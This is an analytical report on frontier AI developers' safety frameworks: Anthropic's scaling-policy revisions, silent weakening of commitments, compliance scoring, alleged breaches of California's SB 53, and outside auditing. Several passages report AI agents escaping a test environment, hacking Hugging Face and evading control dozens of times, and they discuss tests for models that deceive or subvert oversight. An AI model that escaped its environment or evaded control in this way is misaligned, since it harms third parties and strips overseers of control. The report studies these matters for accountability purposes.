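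Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). An ASL-2 model might give information about biological weapons that was too unreliable to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model hard for criminals to steal. Before Anthropic could release it, experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

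The tests also had to give enough warning. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, the threshold would be 100. A model could narrowly pass at 99 units and not be tested again until 396, still well short of 600.

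### The pledge to pause, from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic could almost never use rivals' behaviour as an excuse. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it measured its models' risk against a world without other companies' language models. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

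Anthropic's board could amend the policy, and in October 2024 it approved version 2.0. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it didn't think the science of testing could support such a precise margin, and it extended the longest gap between tests from three months to six. If safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", for instance with measures that were quicker to put in place and gave the same assurance. Elsewhere the policy kept a duty to stop, and as late as version 2.2 Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate.

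The exception for rivals became much wider in version 2.0. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force and excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with access to the model's weights, from the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little risk. The argument may be right, but the exclusion also made the security standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

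### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Interim measures, or restrict release and scaling | Delay required only in two situations, both dependent on competitors |
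| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state hackers | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports on risk | Reports tied to particular thresholds | A public Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Plans for better safeguards | Overviews on a public page | A detailed public roadmap of non-binding goals |
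| Outside review | Expert feedback | Full public review, required only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It makes no promise if the race is close and even one such competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is the situation that worries race modellers most.

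Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By version 3.4, Anthropic had also said it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations its commitments didn't cover. But the same version reduced the guaranteed audience for completely unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

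### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and said that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says its top standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

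In the policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), differs from the official one in that he does not regard the AI race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever the rival hoped to inspire.

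He complained mainly that the old policy distorted judgments inside Anthropic. If the company declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have to stop or slow down. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't crossed it, although he didn't think the company had actually made unreasonable decisions. He had also seen that targets worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. The pressure to meet ASL-3 led researchers to develop much better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But the next level's targets seemed so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements to security.

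The distortion is a serious problem, but it is also a reason to let someone else judge the tests. Anthropic could have kept the pledge to pause and asked an outside body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would not have answered Karnofsky's other objection, that pausing alone would probably do little good.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Zhu found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, have clauses that can make their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable protection. When it published the clause, OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, allows the company to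 consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a release, which outsiders can see. Google DeepMind's doesn't depend on a particular event and leaves more to the company's judgment. Anthropic's earlier clause could apply even before a rival had reached the threshold. Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 reverses Anthropic's starting position. The company used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises more if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

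All these clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds, which follows the same replacement logic as the experiment with mice. Suppose a terrorist group has no chance of success without an unguarded model, a 10% chance with one and an 11% chance with two. If two developers have each released such a model, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, even though together they have created a risk of 11%.

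Anthropic at least has to show its reasoning. If it relies on a marginal-risk argument while the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

### Twelve revisions, commitment by commitment

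Anthropic's pledge attracted a lot of attention, but most changes to safety frameworks don't. In *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what a test result would lead to. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section wasn't. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change and its direction. A change was silent if the account didn't mention it at all, and partly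 announced if the account named the subject but not what happened to it.

The formulas for the silent revision rate are:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers published an account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118/392). The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

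Some examples show how much the accounts varied:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a high-risk model | Deploy with mitigations that reduce the risk | Stated the change |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold of substantially faster AI progress, "e.g. 2x" | The same without a number | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
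| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at its discretion | Did not mention it |
| xAI | A dishonesty rate below one-half on a named test | General criteria for acceptable risk | None |

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments they changed, or 75%. That share falls to about 48% of all material changes if we also count the 173 new commitments. Developers also left roughly 230 commitments materially unchanged, so the typical revision combined weaker old promises with new ones. These counts give every commitment equal weight, although a new promise to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to pause.

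Developers were less open about weakenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but by the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers apparently mention the subject about as often in both cases, but are less likely to say that a commitment has become weaker than that it has become stronger. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than carelessness, which would affect both kinds of change alike, but does not infer intent. The people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe what they have added.

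Anthropic's rewrite shows how a developer can be open about revising its framework without disclosing every change. The company published about 14,000 words on version 3.0, which made clear that the pause pledge had ended. But of the version's 86 material changes, 58 were silent by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, that list had one item, the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

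### From version 3.0 to 3.1

Zhu also traced a small revision of the RSP, version 3.1, which appeared on 2 April 2026. Anthropic had published a redline for it, a copy that marks every edit. Of the 61 commitments traced, 56 had not materially changed, four were weaker and one was new.

The redline marked all five changes, so the silent revision rate is zero for a reader who has it. Anthropic's website and the policy's changelog announced only three. They named the subject of a fourth, which concerned how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but did not mention the fifth, which affected when an internal model has to appear in a Risk Report.

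- Strict rate: (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%
- Lenient rate: 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

The two prose accounts also differed from each other. On its website, Anthropic described two minor updates that it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, while the changelog listed three. A redline avoids this problem, but it marks a corrected comma in the same way as a weaker promise. The redline also didn't show whether the last two changes strengthened or weakened the policy.

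### How reliable the counts are

The study's largest weakness is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, so Anthropic's models assessed its own documents and its rivals'. Zhu, whose hypothesis was being tested, wrote the coding rules and reviewed the disputed cases. Zhu released the texts and the codes, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

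The models agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a developer had announced a change or only partly announced it. The strict rate was much more robust than the lenient one. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

The rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. If a developer announces "less detailed security rules" and this affects six commitments, counting by commitment can give several silent changes where counting by section gives none. Zhu gets a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20% when counting by section. The comparison of weakenings with strengthenings uses only 54 strengthenings, and several revisions contained four or fewer. There is also no comparable study of other industries, so 64% may be normal for documents that companies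 write about themselves.

Zhu would require developers to list each material change and its direction, a proposal that doesn't depend much on the exact percentages. California requires a justification for a material change, and the EU's code calls for an explanation of how and why a framework changed, but a developer can satisfy both with a general description. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, so there is no sign yet that a duty to give reasons makes changes easier to find.

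### Pauses and calls for restraint in 2026

Developers' behaviour in 2026 did not always weaken along with their texts. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

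Employees and chief executives also called for everyone to slow down. The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, concerned automated AI development in particular. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call. His call is consistent with version 3.0, in which Anthropic is willing to hold back if its competitors do too. But neither call included any commitments, and chief executives can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up while it remains unlikely.

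The pauses are better evidence of restraint because OpenAI lost some time to them. The pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model show that a developer can stop for a while without waiting for the others. They don't show that a developer would stop for the many months that the strongest safeguards might take.

These steps did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In it, the center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop the pause pledge. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist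 Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, which measures distrust of Anthropic more than the danger of its models. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

### Whether dropping the pledge was erosion or candour

Critics of version 3.0 often care most about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that conditions could be clear and still change. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything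 if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firm promise, though the policy had always allowed revisions.

Even so, few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises and should be trusted less for it, but that announcing the change in advance was much better than making it quietly on the day of a dangerous release. Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, asked only that people update their opinion of such promises.

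Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a more positive one. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They argued that if the company had kept the pledge and relied on its exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought an open change of policy was better. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be judging its own work, and that other developers would copy the retreat without adding Risk Reports.

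The change was erosion, because it weakened a safeguard that Anthropic had adopted and people had relied on. One commenter on LessWrong said that some people had made career decisions because of the safeguard. Anthropic was candid about the main change, though not about all the others, and its candor didn't restore the safeguard.

How much protection disappeared is less certain. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the pledge mostly worked indirectly, by pushing staff to finish safeguards in time and by making a breach embarrassing. Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have been a more credible warning than a report admitting to high risk. The new roadmap may replace some of the internal pressure, but not that warning.

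Acting alone, any developer can stop training a model, but it can't stop its rivals or build the kind of security that RAND thinks needs a government's help. The 2023 pledge required only that Anthropic stop, so the company could have kept it alone, but it later decided that stopping alone would be unwise. Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start, as Habryka pointed out, and fewer people would have felt misled.

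A conditional promise could be more useful than the old one if several developers made matching promises. Each would then have a reason to hold back while the others did, but would need to know what safeguards its rivals really had. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

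## Compliance scoring: whether developers do what their rules say

A developer's promises are public, but most of the evidence about whether it keeps them stays inside the company, so outsiders have the same trouble judging Anthropic that Anthropic has judging its rivals. Researchers score companies on the evidence the companies publish, and since autumn 2026 a few outside evaluators have been working in Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices.

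### Two kinds of decoupling

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because investors, regulators and the public expect respectable organisations to have them. If a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper, lets staff do something else, and avoids close inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying, because people can sincerely value the rule and assume that someone else is applying it.

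Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving its purpose. They called this means–ends decoupling, and called Meyer and Rowan's problem policy–practice decoupling. They expected means–ends decoupling to become more common, because outside monitoring makes a rule harder to ignore without ensuring that it works.

A developer that promises a safety report with every release but publishes it weeks late is not following its own rules. A developer can also test each finished model exactly as promised and still miss a danger that comes from an unfinished one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not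 have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

A checklist can reveal a missing report, but a developer with a means–ends problem may pass every item on the list.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered areas including testing, security and public reporting, but provided no way to check compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

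The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Some of the averages mean less than they appear to:

| Promise | Average score | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Secure unreleased model weights | 17% | Publishing the details could help thieves |
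| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% | Few; companies have good reason to advertise rewards |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got full marks |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% | Members may not share anything about risks there |

Eleven companies scored zero on model weight security. A zero means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence of compliance. It does not show that the company broke its commitment. Companies promised to publish something in only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have excellent security and say nothing about it. Some of the companies hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

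Missing documentation can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one company keeps 80% of its promises but documents only 60% of those it keeps, while another keeps half of its promises and documents all of those. The first company scores 48% and the second scores 50%.

Still, security concerns don't justify publishing nothing, because Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published something adequate for each indicator on model weights. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. And a company that was already doing what it promised before 2023 got the same credit as one that started because of its promise. The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which companies had published some evidence of action.

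### Later scores and late reports

Companies have become less open since then, by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall comes from harder questions and new companies added in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Because the index measures disclosure, these scores are very little evidence of whose models are dangerous.

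In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades how good companies' practices are, not whether companies follow their own rules. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. A developer that promised very little could keep every promise and still get a D, so the grades are weak evidence about compliance, but they may help identify rules that are too feeble to work.

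The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Only twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had missed the deadline by many months. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took six.

Several developers also released models before publishing a safety report, or without one:

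| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | In August | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model. Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on a label the developer chose. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since it already had more capable models on the market. Google's is weaker, because calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the harm the public can do with it.

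### Alleged breaches of California's law

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can also be breaking the law. The first public allegation came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was "activating the associated safeguards", though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold.

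The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said this model had shown no such autonomy in tests, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

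OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then chose the reading that let it release the model, though it may have intended that reading from the start, as it says. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write more clearly.

The second allegation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to satisfy regulators, with risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would assign each new model a tier in all four categories. The safety reports for its next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September, contained none of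 these tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. However, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, which would keep its promise to assess each model. But SB 53 also requires developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and readers can't find these summaries in the safety reports.

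The most serious case began with the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Two critics, one of them the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised further safeguards before continuing development. Yet *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the attack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents. That duty covers narrowly defined events, such as deaths and injuries, or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law itself therefore allows means–ends decoupling, since a developer could fully comply with the reporting rule while its agents hacked another company.

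California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

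In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. The 80 incidents support the state's case only if OpenAI should have prevented or disclosed them. A developer that looks hard for such incidents will also find more of them than a developer that doesn't look.

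None of these allegations is an established breach. All of them concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because it made promises precise enough to check. It is almost impossible to catch a developer breaking a framework that says only that it will "take appropriate measures". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a pattern of developers not keeping commitments that conflict with a release, but the Midas Project is a watchdog that collects violations and doesn't count the promises developers kept.

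There is even less evidence from Europe. The EU's AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the lack of earlier fines is no evidence of whether they complied. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. X replied that it did not tolerate such material and had restricted image editing.

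### What an auditor needs

Public evidence can't settle most of these disputes, because the deciding facts are in test results and internal messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts check developers' claims using confidential information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would interview staff and need access to the models' inner workings, training processes and records.

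The proposal grades audits by four assurance levels. Level 1 was the best practice when the paper appeared in January, and at that level auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more confidential information and a view of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

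To keep auditors independent, the plan would have them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, since Thompson saw that dependence as the weakness in credit ratings. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from the plan, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

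How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained simulated auditors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. Measuring whether a model treated two groups differently took mainly data and computing power, but access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to another question. The first layer of internal access was crucial for catching a language model in a lie, and further layers added much less. The models tested were small classifiers and four open language models, all much simpler than frontier systems, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. The result on replaced answers matters most for compliance, because it concerns a developer that tries to fool its auditor.

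### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI followed a month later with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ a lot, and all of them give outsiders more than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had:

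| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks across the company | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Access only within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only tests done after the main training |
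| Investigators of the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days | Seven questions agreed in advance | No queries to the main model; OpenAI could redact |

The METR team has desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

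That reason is legitimate, and it is also a safety argument, because publishing research methods could speed up the race. METR also had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they still have to trust METR's conclusions. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and review by other experts would help most in such cases.

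Trust in METR therefore matters a great deal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't one, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. This last objection is the hardest to answer. Friendships can bias a report, but METR has at least disclosed them. Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. The bad publicity may be enough to deter Anthropic in ordinary times, but perhaps not when a finding threatens a major release.

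OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he adds that Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, which these agreements don't provide. Unless OpenAI widens the access later, an arrangement meant to remedy decoupling is itself a small example of it. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

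Transluce has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the job as reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This directly checks for means–ends decoupling, since OpenAI could run all its tests faithfully and still miss the behaviour they are supposed to find.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

An audit can have the same defect as the rules it checks. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found this in American crime laboratories, which use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it and work out which samples it can handle, for example how many people's DNA a mixture may contain. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes how to do this.

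Jin and colleagues compared five laboratories' published reports with the standard. All five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. Its writers wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it had failed in testing, but the laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. They mostly tested the software alone, although an analyst's choices strongly affect the result, and their reports left out details outsiders would need to check the work.

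Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined, and laboratories can meet its instructions to "address" or "consider" problems with little or no testing. This matters in court, because one federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. Two others excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested, so a judge can use a clear limit if the audit provides one.

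Passing an audit is informative only if developers with inadequate safeguards fail it. Suppose half of all developers have adequate safeguards, and an audit passes all of those and 90% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate from 50% to just 53%. If the audit passed only 20% of the rest, a pass would raise it to 83%.

Five reports on one standard can't establish how common empty audits are. The laboratories were also testing software that they wanted to use themselves, so they had less independence than METR has at Anthropic. But if a standard is so vague that it asks a developer only to "consider" loss of control, even an honest, independent auditor has to pass a developer that wrote one paragraph about it. A better rule would require the developer to list the conditions under which its safeguards failed, and forbid it to use the model in those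 conditions.

Jin and colleagues want standards to specify who must do what and the minimum work required. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, because AI changes quickly and developers can learn to pass fixed tests. A standard could do both by specifying the questions auditors must answer and letting them choose their methods.

Someone would still have to check whether auditors were passing every developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. Without such a body, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can invite a different evaluator next time.
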